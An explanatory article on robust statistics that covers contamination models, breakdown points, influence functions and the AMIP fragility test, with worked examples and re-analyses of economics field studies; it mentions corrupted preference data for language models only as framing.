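# Robust statistics under contamination: breakdown points, influence functions and corrupted preference data

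## What contaminated data are and what an estimator does with them

Robust statistics studies how estimates behave when some of the data are wrong, and how to design estimates that stay close to the truth anyway. Data can be wrong because of a copying error, a faulty instrument, a model that fits only roughly, or a person who wants to change the result. Statisticians developed the field from the 1960s onwards, mostly for measurements in science and industry. The same mathematics applies to the human preference data that developers use to rank and train language models.

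### Samples, populations and estimators

A population is the probability distribution under study, and a sample is a finite set of records drawn from it. An estimator is a rule that uses the sample to estimate some quantity of the population. Two examples are the mean, which is the sum of the values divided by their number, and the median, which is the middle value when they are sorted. For a symmetric population, such as a normal distribution, both estimate the same centre.

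An estimate can miss its target through variance or bias. Variance measures how widely estimates scatter across repeated samples, and bias is the gap between their average and the true value. More data reduce the variance. With 10,000 clean records from a population whose standard deviation is 1, the mean typically misses by about 0.01. If 1% of the records read 10 units too high, they shift the mean by 0.1, ten times the sampling error, and the shift would be the same in a sample a hundred times larger. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, point out that under contamination the error typically has a floor that no amount of data removes. This happens because contamination can make two different clean populations identical, and then even an infinite sample cannot distinguish them.

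An estimator can be treated as a function T of a distribution. A sample of n records defines an empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each record. If F(m) is the probability of a value at or below m, the mean is T(F) = ∫ x dF(x), and the median is the smallest m for which F(m) ≥ 1/2. Both formulas also apply to the population distribution, and under mild conditions the estimate approaches the population value T(F) as the sample grows. Contamination replaces the clean distribution F₀ with some other distribution F, and the damage is the difference T(F) − T(F₀).

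If 10% of the records in a standard normal population, with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, are replaced by 100, the mean moves to 10. The median moves to about 0.14, the point m at which 0.9 × Φ(m) = 0.5, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the bad records are a million instead, the mean is 100,000 and the median is still about 0.14. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, described the contrast in terms of continuity, noting that the mean is nowhere continuous as a function of distributions because an arbitrarily small probability, placed far enough away, can move it any distance.

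### How records go wrong

Hampel separated three reasons why real data depart from a model: rounding and other small inaccuracies, gross errors such as a misplaced decimal point, and the model itself being only an approximation. A spot check of medical records in one clinic found 8–12% gross errors, and a study of seismogram readings found 5% definite gross errors and another 2% suspected ones. Hampel judged that 5–10% wrong values is the rule rather than the exception. People largely copied these data by hand, so the figures are a poor guide to the error rate of any modern dataset. Some gross errors stand out as outliers, but others lie among the good values, and an analyst usually cannot find them one by one.

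The list of causes has since grown to include sabotage. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes a range of causes, from errors by the person who curates the data to data poisoning, the deliberate and malicious corruption of training data.

We can call a record wrong only if we have some idea of what correct records look like. An extreme value may be a mistake or a genuine member of a population with a long tail. In Hampel's example, the average income of a country must include the very rich, so a method that discounts them estimates a different quantity. Robust methods therefore start from an assumption about the clean data, for instance that they are roughly normal or that their variance is limited.

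### Models of contamination

The oldest formal model is the mixture that the Swiss statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964:

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH

Each record comes from the clean distribution F₀ with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the contamination fraction, and otherwise from H, which can be any distribution and is unknown to the analyst. This model describes adding bad records to the data, so every set of values keeps at least 1 − ε times its probability under F₀.

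Deletion removes records instead of adding them. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* defines it as sampling from F₀ conditional on an event of probability 1 − ε, so a share ε of the population never reaches the analyst. Deletion usually distorts the mean less than addition does, because a missing record can move the mean far only if its value was extreme.

A wider model allows any F within total variation distance ε of F₀. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of values. Moving probability ε from some values to others gives a distribution at distance ε, so this model combines deletion and addition. It includes every Huber mixture, because |F(S) − F₀(S)| = ε|H(S) − F₀(S)| ≤ ε for any set S. It also includes distributions that no Huber mixture with the same ε can produce, such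 as a normal distribution that has lost the top ε of its probability.

In all these models, the corruption changes the population distribution, and the analyst then receives untampered draws from the corrupted distribution. In the strong contamination model, an adversary instead inspects the n clean records, picks any m = εn of them, and replaces them with arbitrary values. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes this as a total variation ball around the empirical distribution instead of the population distribution.

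A small example shows how addition and replacement differ. Suppose the clean records are the whole numbers from 1 to 9, and the adversary changes two records to push the estimates upwards.

| Change | Records left | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Delete 1 and 2 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Add two records of 1,000 | 11 | 185.9 | 6 |
| Replace 1 and 2 with two records of 1,000 | 9 | 226.9 | 7 |

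Replacing records moves the median twice as far as adding the same number, because each replaced record leaves the low side and joins the high side. A claim that an estimator tolerates a given number of bad records is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether they were added to the data or replaced good ones.

Label flips are a restricted kind of replacement in which the adversary can change a record's label but not its input. In a preference comparison, where the label records which of two responses was judged better, a flip swaps the winner and the loser. The label can only name one of the two responses, so the extreme values that can ruin a mean do not arise. Flips still do more damage than the same number of added records. If response A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with response B, adding ten records in favour of B lowers A's share to 54.5%, while flipping ten of A's wins lowers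 it to 50%.

### Which models are stronger

One contamination model is stronger than another if its adversary can do everything the other's can and more. By this definition, the Huber mixture and deletion are both weaker than the total variation ball, and strong contamination is stronger than it, apart from chance variation in the number of bad records in a random draw. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) adds a model between the Huber mixture and strong contamination, in which the adversary chooses all the bad records in advance and can coordinate them, but has not seen the clean ones.

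Which contamination model covers label flips depends on how the adversary picks the labels. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) treats corruption that affects only the response variable, and may depend on the inputs, as a special case of the Huber mixture. An adversary who flips only the comparisons that A won can exceed what a Huber mixture allows. With ε = 0.1, a Huber mixture cannot push A's share below 0.9 × 60% = 54%, but the selective flips in the example above lowered it to 50%. Such flips fall under the total variation ball, or under strong contamination if the adversary has read the data first.

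Whether secrecy protects a dataset depends on how much an adversary gains from seeing the data. Canonne and colleagues report that estimating the mean of a normal population in many dimensions takes the same number of records, up to constant factors, whether or not the adversary has seen the data. Seeing the data does matter for testing whether that mean is zero or at least some distance away. When the number of dimensions is very large, the test needs only roughly ε times as many records if the adversary has not seen the data, where ε is the contaminated fraction. At 1% contamination that is a hundredfold reduction, ignoring logarithmic terms. The reduction probably has little practical use, because the test that achieves it takes too long to compute, and their evidence suggests that no fast test can match it.

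Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any procedure that works on n records against an adversary who has not seen the data can be made to work almost as well against a fully informed one. The analyst collects a much larger sample, which the adversary corrupts, and runs the procedure on n records picked at random from the corrupted sample. The adversary can tailor the corruption to the full sample but cannot know which records the procedure will use. Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data are not much more robust than public data. However, their guarantee lets the larger sample grow with the fourth power of n, and they show that some tasks require a substantial increase, so secrecy may still help an analyst with a fixed dataset. For the simpler task of deciding between two candidate distributions, *On the Sample Complexity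 of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds that the number of records needed is comparable for informed and uninformed adversaries after a slight rescaling of ε.

### Random error and the worst case

Random error follows a process that an analyst may be able to describe. Suppose the annotators who supply the comparisons are tired and flip 10% of them at random. A's true share of 60% then appears as 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%. An analyst who knows the flip rate can recover the true share exactly: (0.58 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.60. An adversary who also flips 10% of the comparisons can lower A's share to 50%, and the analyst cannot correct for this because they do not know which way the flips went.

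A worst-case bound is the largest value of |T(F) − T(F₀)| over every F that the model allows. Random flips at rate ε, a jammed sensor and an optimal attack each produce one such F, so a single bound covers them all and the analyst need not find out which one occurred. The bound can be far larger than the error that careless annotators actually cause, and it holds only while the corrupted share is at most ε. These models do not cover slight errors in every record, such as rounding, and *Introduction to Robust Statistics* treats those separately as a matter of numerical stability.

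### The early history

The word "robustness" seems to have entered statistics in a 1953 article by George Box, according to *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003). The American statistician John Tukey showed in 1960 why it mattered. He studied the mixture (1 − ε)N(0, 1) + εN(0, 9), in which a few observations come from a normal distribution with the same centre and three times the standard deviation. On clean normal data, the mean absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation at measuring spread. Tukey found that a little contamination makes the mean absolute deviation the more efficient of the two. The crossover is at ε = 0.0018, about two observations in a thousand (Tukey printed 0.018, and Huber later corrected it). At ε = 0.1 the efficiency of the mean falls to about 70%, by Hampel's account, while a mean that drops the lowest and highest 6% of values stays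 above roughly 95% throughout. Others had used such mixtures before, as *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) notes, but Tukey was apparently the first to recognise how sensitive standard methods are to departures too small to notice.

Huber turned the observation into a theory in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted in 1992). He let the contaminating distribution be arbitrary and derived estimators, intermediate between the mean and the median, that perform best in the worst case. In *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Hampel (1992) credits the paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definition of an approximately valid model. In his 1968 doctoral thesis, Hampel treated estimators as functions of distributions and studied how stable those functions are.

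### Two questions about any estimator

Huber later compared the stability of an estimator to that of a bridge, in a passage that *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) reproduces. An engineer wants to know what load would bring the bridge down and how far it bends under a lighter one. The first corresponds to what Hampel called the breakdown point, the share of corrupted data at which the estimate can end up anywhere. The bending corresponds to the error that a smaller share causes, which Hampel's influence function measures for a vanishingly small amount of corruption. An estimator that does well on one measure may do badly on the other. Huber thought that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% was as foolish as uncritically using a method with one below 5%.

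## The breakdown point: how much corruption an estimator survives

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its value on clean data. It is 0 for the mean of a large sample and 1/2 for the median. Most other estimators of a single quantity have breakdown points between these two values.

### Two definitions

Hampel introduced the idea in his 1968 thesis, where he approximated the effect of small amounts of contamination by a straight line. He wanted a rough indication of how far from the clean distribution such an approximation could be of use. The simplest one he could think of was the distance to the nearest distribution at which the estimate becomes infinite. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, write the definition in this form:

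ε*(T, F₀) = inf { ε > 0 : sup D(T(F), T(F₀)) = ∞ }, with the supremum over all F such that d(F, F₀) < ε

Here d is a distance between distributions and D is a distance between estimates, which for a location estimator is |T(F) − T(F₀)|. For each ε, there is a worst error that any distribution closer than ε to F₀ can cause. The breakdown point is the value of ε at which this error becomes infinite. Hampel used the Prohorov distance for d. Roughly, two distributions are within ε of each other by this measure if moving a share ε of the probability anywhere, and the rest by no more than ε, turns the first into the second. This distance therefore covers rounding as well as gross errors.

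In 1983 David Donoho and Huber published a simpler version that needs no probability distribution. Take a sample x of n records and let an adversary replace k of them with arbitrary values, which gives a new sample y. The finite-sample breakdown point is

ε*ₙ(T, x) = (1/n) × min { k : sup D(T(y), T(x)) = ∞ }, with the supremum over all y that differ from x in at most k records

Sources define the breakdown point in two ways. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics*, uses the smallest fraction of corrupted records that can make the estimator break down, as in the formula above, so the mean of n records has a breakdown point of 1/n. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, and the lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) use the largest fraction that the estimator survives, which for the mean is 0. The two figures always differ by 1/n, which is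 negligible in a large sample but confusing in a small one.

### A sample of five

The values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean and median of 4. If an adversary replaces the 6 with 1,000, the mean rises to 202.8 and the median stays at 4. A larger replacement would raise the mean further, without limit, so the mean breaks down at 1/5.

Two replacements can shift the median only a little. If the adversary replaces 2 and 3 with 1,000s, the sorted values are 4, 5, 6, 1,000 and 1,000, and the median is 6. As long as three genuine values remain, the median must stay between 2 and 6. With a third replacement, the sample can become 2, 3, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000, and the adversary can set the median to any value. The median's breakdown point here is 3/5, or 2/5 if defined as the largest fraction of corruption it survives.

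An adversary who can only add records needs more of them to break down the median, but one is still enough for the mean. Adding a single value of 1,000 raises the mean to 170, and the bad record makes up 1/6 of the enlarged sample. After four additions of 1,000, the median of the nine values is 6. A fifth addition raises the median to 503, halfway between 6 and 1,000. The adversary must add as many records as the sample originally held, so the median's breakdown point under addition is 5/10. Deletion cannot break down either estimator, because the remaining values all lie between 2 and 6.

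### Why one half is the limit for location

A location estimator is translation equivariant if adding a constant c to every value adds c to the estimate. The mean and the median both have this property. Analysts would normally require it, because otherwise the estimate would depend on where the measuring scale has its zero. For a sample of n values, no translation-equivariant estimator can have a breakdown point above ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down.

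For the proof, let k = ⌊(n+1)/2⌋, which is n/2 rounded up, so n − k is at most k.

1. Keep the first n − k values of the sample x and add c to the other k. The new sample y differs from x in k records.
2. Subtract c from every value in y to get a sample z. The last k values return to their originals, and the first n − k are now c too low. So z differs from x in n − k records, which is no more than k.
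3. By equivariance, T(y) − T(z) = c. At least one of these two estimates must therefore lie c/2 or more away from T(x).
4. The adversary can make c as large as they like, so k replacements are enough to break the estimator down.

With the five numbers and c = 1,000, y is 2, 3, 1,004, 1,005, 1,006 and z is −998, −997, 4, 5, 6. Each sample contains at least two genuine values, and any equivariant estimator must give answers exactly 1,000 apart on the two samples. The median gives 1,004 and 4. Since the median of n values survives any fewer than k replacements, it attains the bound.

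The argument depends on the bad records being an exact shifted copy of good ones. Davies and Gather compared two samples of six values. The first contains 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, and the same three values shifted upwards by λ. The second is identical except that one of the shifted values is 0.01 too high. As λ grows, every translation-equivariant estimator breaks down on the first sample. The median also breaks down on the second, but an equivariant estimator that searches for the exact pattern 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 does not. Davies and Gather had computer vision in mind, where a few points close to a straight line may be the signal and 99% of the data may be noise. Rousseeuw replied that breakdown is a worst-case notion, so one bad configuration is enough for the proof. Hampel guessed that the pattern-seeking estimator would have a breakdown point of only 0.005 by his own definition, which also allows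 small shifts in the good records.

### Breakdown points of common estimators

The table lists four estimators of location and three of scale, or spread. The trimmed mean drops the m lowest and m highest values and averages the rest. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator is the median of the averages of all pairs of values. The interquartile range is the distance between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted sample, and the median absolute deviation is the median distance of the values from the sample median.

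| Estimator | Replacements needed | Breakdown point in large samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | m + 1 | share trimmed from each end |
| Median | ⌊(n+1)/2⌋ | 1/2 |
| Hodges–Lehmann | about 0.29n | 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0 |
| Interquartile range | about n/4 | 1/4 |
| Median absolute deviation | ⌊n/2⌋ if no values repeat | 1/2 |

The figure for the Hodges–Lehmann estimator follows from counting pairs. If a share ε of the records is bad, about (1 − ε)² of the pairs contain only good records. The median of the pair averages is safe while this share is above one half, which holds until ε reaches 1 − 1/√2. The other entries follow from counting along the sorted sample. To ruin a trimmed mean, for example, the adversary needs one more bad value on one side than the trimming removes. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators*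 applies the same counting to any single position in the sorted sample. The minimum and the maximum are as fragile as the mean, and no position has a higher breakdown point than the median.

M-estimators choose the value t that minimises a total loss Σρ(xᵢ − t). A squared loss gives the mean, and an absolute loss gives the median. The derivative ψ = ρ′ measures how strongly each observation pulls on the estimate. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, showed that for a symmetric loss the breakdown point is 1/2 whenever ψ is bounded and never decreases. It is also 1/2 for redescending estimators, in which the pull of extreme observations fades to zero, provided the loss grows without limit. If the loss levels off, the breakdown point is typically slightly below 1/2 and depends on the sample.

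Huber's formula for a loss that levels off comes from a comparison of two costs. Scale the loss so that its upper limit is 1, and let A be the smallest total loss on the n clean records. Now let the adversary add m identical records very far away. An estimate among the clean records costs about A + m, because each bad record contributes the maximum loss of 1. An estimate at the bad cluster costs about n. The estimate jumps to the cluster once m reaches n − A, when the bad records make up a share

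ε* = (n − A) / (2n − A)

of the enlarged sample. If A is 20% of n, this is about 44%. The tighter the clean records are, relative to the width of the loss function, the closer it gets to 1/2.

David Tyler, a discussant of *Breakdown and Groups*, concluded from this formula that a higher breakdown point does not necessarily mean a better redescending estimator. Widening the loss function raises the breakdown point but also makes the estimator behave more like the mean on ordinary data. In Tyler's simulated example, 80% of the values came from a standard normal distribution and 20% from a narrow cluster around 5. With a very narrow loss function, the estimate fell on the small cluster and would have gone to infinity if the cluster had. With a very wide one, the estimate was essentially the sample mean, but it would have stayed bounded even if 45% of the data had gone to infinity. Tyler also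 noted that only a compact cluster can break down redescending estimators. If the bad values are more spread out than the good ones, the estimate stays bounded even when the bad values are in the majority.

### Scale estimates can collapse

A scale estimate can fail by growing without limit (explosion) or by shrinking to zero (collapse). Collapse matters because analysts often divide by a scale estimate, for instance to measure how unusual an observation is. Rousseeuw therefore computes a breakdown point for each kind of failure and reports the smaller. Measuring the distance between two scale estimates as |log(σ₁/σ₂)| gives the same result, because this distance becomes infinite in both cases. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points* uses a more general rule, under which an estimator breaks down when no closed and bounded set inside the range of permitted values can contain its estimates.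 This rule counts collapse as breakdown because zero lies on the edge of the permitted range for a scale.

Explosion of a scale estimate can hide the record that caused it. In Rousseeuw's example of ten incomes on a logarithmic scale, nine are between 9.52 and 10.47 and the tenth is 15.21. The tenth raises the standard deviation from 0.27 to 1.68. It then lies only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the usual rule of flagging anything beyond 3 misses it. The same income lies 31 normalised interquartile ranges from the median.

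The median absolute deviation of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 is 1. An adversary must replace three of these values to make it arbitrarily large, but only two to reduce it to zero. For example, replacing 2 and 6 with 4s gives 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, which has a median absolute deviation of zero. Repeated values in the original sample make this even easier. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give a sample of eleven values in which 1.3 occurs five times. Changing one more value to 1.3 reduces the median absolute deviation from 0.2 to 0, so its breakdown point on this sample is 1/11, although statisticians commonly quote 1/2.

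Their general bound accounts for such ties. If a share Δ of the records has the same value, no scale estimator that responds properly to shifts and changes of unit can have a breakdown point above ⌊(n − nΔ + 1)/2⌋/n. For the eleven values the limit is 3/11, and they constructed a modified median absolute deviation that reaches it. Ratings on a five-point scale usually contain ties, so the textbook figure of 1/2 is a poor guide for such data.

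The breakdown point also depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. Moving the middle half of a continuous population onto its median reduces the median absolute deviation to zero, but changes the cumulative distribution function by at most 1/4 at any point. Davies and Gather note that the breakdown point is 1/4 under the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest such change.

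### Estimators that never break down

An estimator that always returns 0 has a breakdown point of 1, since no corruption can move it. In a published reply to Davies and Gather, the statistician Xuming He gave a less obvious example, an ordinary estimator whose answer is cut off at −n and n, where n is the sample size. With 1,000 clean records centred on 4, the cut-off doesn't change the mean, and it is even less likely to matter in larger samples. A single bad record can still move the estimate from 4 to 1,000, but the breakdown point is formally 1 because the estimate can never go beyond the cut-off.

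Translation equivariance rules out both examples. Davies and Gather argued that comparing breakdown points is useful only among estimators with some such property, and said they knew of no other way to show that the highest breakdown point for a reasonable class of estimators is below 1. Giving up equivariance is sensible in some cases, such as when an analyst knows in advance that the answer lies in a certain range and cuts the estimate off at the ends of that range.

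The discussants mostly accepted the criticism but disagreed about the remedy. Xuming He thought statisticians should follow the spirit of the definition and distrust any claim of a breakdown point of 1. Tyler and Hannu Oja suggested counting an estimator as broken once it reaches the edge of its possible values, which would give a constant estimator a breakdown point of 0. Marc Genton and André Lucas proposed that an estimator breaks down when it no longer carries information about the clean data.

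Davies and Gather rejected this last proposal, partly because a tiny technical change to an estimator can restore a breakdown point of 1. They also objected that an uninformative estimate need not be a bad one. An insurer that must assume a life expectancy of 75 for every man is using a constant, which has a breakdown point of 0 under the Genton–Lucas approach, but whether the insurer is ruined depends on how far 75 is from the truth. This objection seems right, but it also exposes a weakness of the standard definition, which counts any finite error as survival. Loh calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion" for the related reason that it does not depend on the distribution of the data. A separate measure, the maximum bias curve, shows how large the error can be below the breakdown point.

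### Bounded answers

Correlations lie between −1 and 1 and proportions between 0 and 1, so neither can go to infinity. An analyst who wants a breakdown point for them has to decide what counts as failure, and the obvious choices do not always work. Genton and Lucas considered a time series in which each value is θ times the previous one plus random noise, with θ between −1 and 1. One enormous outlier drives the least-squares estimate of θ to 0, which makes the estimate useless even though 0 is an ordinary value at the centre of the permitted range.

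Hampel recalled that he had correlations in mind when he framed his definition, and that equivariance played no part in it. In an unpublished 1978 thesis, Yves-Laurent Grize worked out the breakdown points of several rank correlations. In one setting they were 0.29 for Kendall's and 0.21 for Spearman's, but the results varied with the clean distribution and the exact definition of failure.

Davies and Gather doubted that such figures describe a breakdown. They took 20 points with a Spearman correlation of −0.332 and moved them one at a time. The correlation was 0.278 after three moves, 0.878 after nine and 1 after fourteen, and at each stage it fairly described the points at their current positions. By contrast, the median of 20 standard normal values remains not far from 0 when nine of them are moved 200 units to the right, but goes to about 100 when a tenth value is moved.

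Logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, has a similar difficulty. Its coefficients can be infinitely large, but its symmetries, such as swapping the two outcomes, do not limit the breakdown point to a value below 1. Davies and Gather showed that adding a small penalty on extreme predictions gives a breakdown point of 1 − k/n with k input variables, which is close to 1 in any large dataset. The Bradley–Terry model for preference comparisons is a logistic regression in which the chance that one item beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. A high breakdown point guarantees only that these fitted scores stay finite. They can still put the items in the wrong order.

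He suggested a more practical criterion for classifiers, that a procedure has broken down when it predicts no better than a random guess. Rankings also need their own criterion, because they can take only finitely many values.

### Malicious and stochastic breakdown

All of these breakdown points assume that an adversary chooses which records to corrupt and what to replace them with. Huber called this malicious breakdown and contrasted it with stochastic breakdown, in which chance determines where the bad records fall. The difference is greatest when the data have a structure an adversary can exploit. Suppose 100 records form 20 groups of five, and an analyst takes the median of each group. An adversary can ruin one median with three bad records in the same group, so the breakdown point of the whole set of medians is 3%. If three bad records fall at random instead, they have about a 1 in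 800 chance of all landing in the same group.

Davies and Gather make a similar point about two-way tables, where an analyst estimates an effect for each row and each column. Bad values in most cells of a single row or column are enough to cause breakdown, and Davies and Gather consider the resulting breakdown point too pessimistic. Some researchers instead describe which patterns of bad cells an estimator can withstand.

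An analyst can also include rough prior information about the bad data in the definition of robustness. *Sign-constrained robust least squares, subjective breakdown point* does this for estimates of stress in the Earth's crust from earthquake records, where at least half of the data are contaminated. Its subjective breakdown point extends the stochastic breakdown that Donoho and Huber proposed in 1983.

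## The influence function: the effect of one observation or a few

The influence function of an estimator is the rate at which the estimate changes as a very small share of the data is placed at a given point. It measures the effect of small errors, which the breakdown point does not measure. Analysts also use it to calculate standard errors and to predict how a result would change if some records were missing.

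### Definition and derivations

Take a population F and move a small share ε of its probability to a single value x. The result is the mixture (1 − ε)F + εδₓ, where δₓ is the distribution that always produces x. Hampel defined the influence function as the derivative of the estimate along this path:

IF(x; T, F) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

A small share ε of bad records at x therefore shifts the estimate by roughly ε × IF(x).

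The mean of the mixture is (1 − ε)μ + εx = μ + ε(x − μ), so the influence function of the mean is x − μ. Its size grows without limit as x moves away from μ. The straight-line prediction from this influence function is exact at any ε.

For the median m, suppose that x lies above it. The added probability is then on the upper side, and the new median m(ε) satisfies (1 − ε)F(m(ε)) = 1/2. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives −F(m) + f(m)m′ = 0, where f is the density of the population. Since F(m) = 1/2, the median moves at the rate m′ = 1/(2f(m)). A value below the median pushes it down at the same rate, so

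IF(x) = sign(x − m) / (2f(m))

In a standard normal population, the density f(m) is 0.399 and the influence is 1.25 in either direction, however extreme x is. For 10% contamination, the predicted shift is 0.125 and the true shift is about 0.14. Because the density is in the denominator, the median is sensitive when few values lie near it, as in a population of two separate clusters of equal size.

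For an M-estimator, the derivatives ψ of the losses sum to zero at the estimate t. In the contaminated population this condition becomes

(1 − ε) E[ψ(Y − t(ε))] + ε ψ(x − t(ε)) = 0

where Y is a draw from F. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives −E[ψ(Y − t)] + ψ(x − t) − t′ E[ψ′(Y − t)] = 0. The first term is zero by the definition of t, which leaves

IF(x) = ψ(x − t) / E[ψ′(Y − t)]

The numerator measures how strongly a record at x pulls on the estimate. The denominator is the average curvature of the loss, and greater curvature makes the record's influence smaller. An M-estimator's influence function has the same shape as its ψ, so a statistician can choose the shape first and then build the estimator from it.

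The same argument works for models with several parameters. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) shows that if the estimate θ solves ΣG(θ, dᵢ) = 0 over the records dᵢ, the influence of a record d is −(E[∂G/∂θ])⁻¹ G(θ, d). This formula covers linear and logistic regression, and therefore the Bradley–Terry model.

### Three summary measures

Hampel summarised the influence function in three numbers. The gross-error sensitivity is the function's largest absolute value. If a small share ε of the records is bad, ε times this value approximates the worst error they can cause, so for well-behaved estimators the gross-error sensitivity is the initial slope of the maximum bias curve. The local-shift sensitivity is the largest value of |IF(x) − IF(y)| / |x − y|, and it measures the effect of moving a record slightly, as rounding does. The rejection point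 is the distance from the centre beyond which a record has no influence.

The table gives these measures for four estimators in a standard normal population. Huber's estimator has ψ(u) = u between −1.5 and 1.5, and ψ is constant beyond each limit. The cut-off mean has ψ(u) = u between −3 and 3, and ψ is zero outside that range.

| Estimator | Gross-error sensitivity | Local-shift sensitivity | Rejection point | Asymptotic variance |
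|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite | 1 | none | 1 |
| Median | 1.25 | infinite | none | 1.57 |
| Huber's estimator | 1.73 | 1.15 | none | 1.04 |
| Cut-off mean | 3.09 | infinite | 3 | 1.03 |

The median has infinite local-shift sensitivity because a record's influence jumps from its full negative value to its full positive value as the record crosses the centre from below. The cut-off mean also has infinite local-shift sensitivity because, at a distance of 3 from the centre, a tiny change in a record can remove all of its influence.

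### Why the squared influence gives the variance

A clean sample also differs slightly from its population, and the influence function predicts the effect of that difference. Each of the n records contributes a share 1/n, so the error of the estimate is approximately the average of their influences:

T(F̂) − T(F) ≈ (1/n) Σ IF(xᵢ)

Here F̂ is the empirical distribution. The influences average zero over the population, so the variance of this sum is E[IF²]/n, where E[IF²] is the asymptotic variance in the table. For the median, the asymptotic variance is 1/(4f(m)²), or 1.57 for normal data. With 10,000 clean records, the median's typical error is 0.0125, compared with 0.01 for the mean. The approximation requires conditions that are hard to state in general, and Broderick and colleagues note that proving the result directly for a particular estimator is often easier.

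### Predicting the effect of a deletion

We can treat deletion the same way by giving each record a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the record is present and 0 if it is not. The derivative of the estimate with respect to wᵢ is the record's influence score. It equals the influence function at that record divided by n, with the empirical distribution in place of the population. Deleting the record should change the estimate by minus its score.

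In the earlier sample of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the score of the 6 is (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. The predicted mean after deleting it is therefore 4 − 0.4 = 3.6, but the actual mean is 3.5. If the 5 is deleted as well, the scores add up to a predicted drop of 0.6, but the actual drop is 1. The prediction divides by the original five records, while the actual mean divides by the three that remain. In a large sample with few deletions, the difference is negligible.

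Broderick and colleagues used this approximation to build a test of published results, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP). It estimates how far an analysis's result could move if an adversary deleted a chosen share α of the data.

1. Choose the quantity of interest and the change Δ that would reverse the conclusion. To reverse the sign of an estimate, Δ is its distance from zero. To remove statistical significance, it is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval.
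2. Run the analysis once and calculate every record's influence score. In a regression with one input and no intercept, the score is xᵢrᵢ/Σx², where rᵢ is the residual, the gap between the observed and fitted outcome.
3. Sort the scores and add up the αn that push the estimate furthest in the direction opposite to the desired change. This sum is the predicted effect of deleting them. To find the smallest sufficient share instead, keep adding records until the sum reaches Δ.
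4. Delete those records and refit the model.

The refit shows whether the predicted change actually occurs. If the conclusion changes, the analyst has found a small deletion that overturns it, but if it doesn't, a different deletion of the same size still might. Checking every deletion is impractical even for small samples. There are over a billion ways to delete 4 records from 400, and at one second each the refits would take more than 33 years.

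### What the economics re-analyses found

Broderick and colleagues applied AMIP to several prominent field studies. One was a randomised trial of microcredit, or small loans, among 16,561 households in Mexico. Access to loans appeared to lower household profits by $4.55 every two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of $5.88. Deleting one household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. Deleting 15 changed it to a gain of $7.03 with a standard error of $2.55, which would normally count as statistically significant.

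The original estimate was within one standard error of zero, so the sign change is less surprising than it may seem. The usual significance test assumes that nobody chose which households to drop based on their effect on the estimate. The 15 deletions therefore show that the estimate is fragile, but they are not evidence that microcredit raised profits.

Other results had looked precise but were fragile. The table includes a study of Oregon's lottery for places in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It also includes Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households. Economists also measured Progresa's effect on these households' better-off neighbours.

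| Outcome | Original estimate (standard error) | Deletions that reversed the sign | Refitted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit in Mexico: profit | −4.55 (5.88) | 1 (0.01%) | 0.40 |
| Microcredit in Mongolia: profit | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 (1.66%) | 0.02 |
| Medicaid: health rated good or better | 0.133 (0.026) | 275 (1.18%) | −0.006 |
| Medicaid: days of good mental health | 2.08 (0.64) | 123 (0.57%) | −0.06 |
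| Progresa: consumption of poor households | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.63%) | −2.6 |
| Progresa: consumption of other households | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 (0.70%) | −0.6 |

Deleting 10 people (0.05%) was enough to remove statistical significance for one Medicaid outcome. The Progresa result for other households lost significance after 3 deletions, although the original researchers had already removed the largest consumption values from that group.

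Broderick and colleagues explain these differences by comparing the signal Δ with the noise σ, the square root of the estimated E[IF²]. The predicted effect of the worst deletion is σ times a factor that depends mainly on α. For α = 1%, the factor is about 0.027 if the influence scores are normally distributed, and it cannot exceed 0.0995 under any distribution. The standard error, σ/√n, shrinks as the sample grows, but the factor for deletions stays the same. In a sample of 22,000 with normally distributed scores, deleting 1% of the records can therefore reverse an estimate that is 3.9 standard errors from zero.

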